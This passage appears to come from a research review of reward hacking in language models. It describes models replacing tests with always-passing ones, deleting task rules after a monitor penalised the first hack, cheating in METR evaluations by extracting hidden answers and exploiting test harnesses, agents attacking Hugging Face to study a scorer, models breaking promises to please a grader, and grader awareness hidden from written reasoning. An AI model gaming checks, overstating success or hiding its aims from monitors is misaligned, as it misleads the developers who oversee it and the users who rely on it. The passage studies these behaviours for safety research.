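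p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises).

Suppose p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The average reward goes up, but the probability of a correct answer drops from 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This calculation requires no assumption about the model's goals. The model only produces more of whatever the checker accepts, and as wrong answers make up a larger share of the accepted ones, they contribute more to the next update.

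Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong, so someone has to check some answers independently. This resembles the earlier result that an agent can't detect corrupt rewards from the rewards themselves. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on independent checks reversed the trend.

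The same process can produce tampering if the model can change the test that checks its solutions. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a number puzzle. The model has to combine integers into an expression that equals a target, using each integer once. It returns both its solution and the test that checks it, and gets full reward if the solution passes the test. It can therefore replace the test with one that always passes, delete the rule that each integer may be used only once, or swap in an easier problem and solve that.

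With ordinary training, the model learned to cheat: in most of its attempts, it returned a test that always passes. The researchers then penalised this hack, the only one their monitor could detect. The model stopped using it, but in about 26% of attempts it now deleted the rule about using each integer once. Developers who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

The switch does not show that the model wanted reward and looked for another way to get it, because the model already used both hacks before reinforcement learning began. After earlier training, it returned an empty test in 2.0% of attempts and deleted the rule in 1.6%. Once the penalty made the first hack a poor way to get reward, reinforcement learning only had to reinforce the second.

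Ward, Hu and colleagues found a better remedy than the penalty. They added two sets of neurons to the model, let attempts that the monitor flagged change only one set, and removed that set after training. Hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. What the removed neurons had learned sometimes carried over to other kinds of hacking in other environments, so the model had learned something at least partly more general than one trick, though not necessarily a desire for reward.

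### What else models learn when they learn to hack

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack during training similar to that used for Anthropic's products. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack led to a drastic increase in other bad behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring systems and sabotage of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

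A model that cheats against its developers' wishes may also take on other traits that human text associates with someone who would do that. This could explain why it would sabotage research. Learned shortcuts and reward-seeking don't easily explain the sabotage, because a habit of fooling tests gives a model no reason to sabotage research, and doing so wouldn't raise its reward in most situations.

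Anthropic's remedy, "inoculation prompting", fits this explanation. During training, the developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still hack and get reward for it, but it is now following instructions, and it shows much less of the other bad behaviour. So the same hacks, with the same rewards, can affect a model differently depending on how the developers describe them. Nobody fully understands why inoculation prompting works, and Rogero notes that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

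*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose as models began to hack, but not in models that never learned to hack. When the training prompts presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, the models that hacked scored about as well on tests of misalignment as those that didn't. The researchers then tried to get the same effect without the prompts by first training a model on invented documents that made the same claim about hacking. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but still became misaligned when it learned to hack. The instructions a model sees while it hacks may therefore affect its alignment more than what it says about hacking.

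Inoculation may also hide some of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues argue in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common remedies can confine bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it, so a model that passes its tests might still misbehave when part of a prompt resembles its training.

### Cheating in the evaluations of 2026

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers:

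| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval is so wide because leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

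METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, which is closer to gaming. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, which is closer to tampering because the submissions made the evaluation do something it wasn't supposed to do. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

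METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation it was in, and was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. A finding by Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, adds to this worry. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to say that it was being tested. It may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without saying so. So when a model doesn't mention its grader, that is only weak evidence that it isn't thinking about the grader.

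Models also seem to cheat outside evaluations. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce of real sessions in which people used AI to write code. Models often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Even in everyday use, however, a model that claims success may be trying to please someone. Findings are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, so they do not clearly support the prediction that interference with reward grows with capability.

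In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task.

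This is unusually direct evidence of interest in a grader, but it isn't firm. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and their data left out a small part of the relevant activity. They also had so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. The evidence also doesn't show the ultimate goals of the agents they studied. An agent aiming only to pass its assigned task would have the same reason to study the scorer as one aiming for reward.

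### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may cheat because it has learned a particular trick or because it seeks the grader's approval, and watching it cheat can't show which. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. A model that seeks approval should change its behaviour to match the new belief, while one that has learned always to skip difficult tests would keep skipping them.

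Telling a model about the grader in a prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents described what different people and systems prefer, but never how AI models behave, so that a model couldn't just copy behaviour it had read about.

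Most of the tests concern programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses double marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how much the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must give the two parties opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference treated it as shared by others. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been following the preference it attributed to users.

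To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had learned to please, but the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training hadn't fully worked, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. Still, the error means the method can miss a model's loyalty to users.

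They then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law, the gap stayed flat or changed much less. If later versions had only absorbed the documents better, all the gaps should have grown. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, perhaps because the models didn't always recall the documents.

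In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its programming task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
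|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents made the late model keep its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. They didn't teach it to break promises, since it was already breaking them at close to the 87% rate before it had learned anything from the documents. There was a similar gap in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

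A fixed shortcut can't explain these results, since the task was the same in both conditions and only the model's beliefs differed. The results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model aim at its grader's judgement, and they count against the view that training reinforces only particular ways of doing a task. They give less support to the prediction that models will seize control of their reward. The model did what it thought the grader would reward, but it had no opportunity in these tests to take a high score directly without doing the work. The method also can't show whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

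o3's written reasoning did not always mention the grader when its actions were aimed at it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, early and late versions of the model mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Some of its reward therefore depended on that representation, whether or not its written reasoning mentioned the grader.

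Learning particular hacks may itself make a model more inclined to follow its grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to reward hack, and asked whether they would follow the grader on a harmless question of style, how to write code that builds a list. Training to hack raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The same sort of training may therefore make one model much more inclined to follow its grader, while another learns little beyond the hacks themselves.
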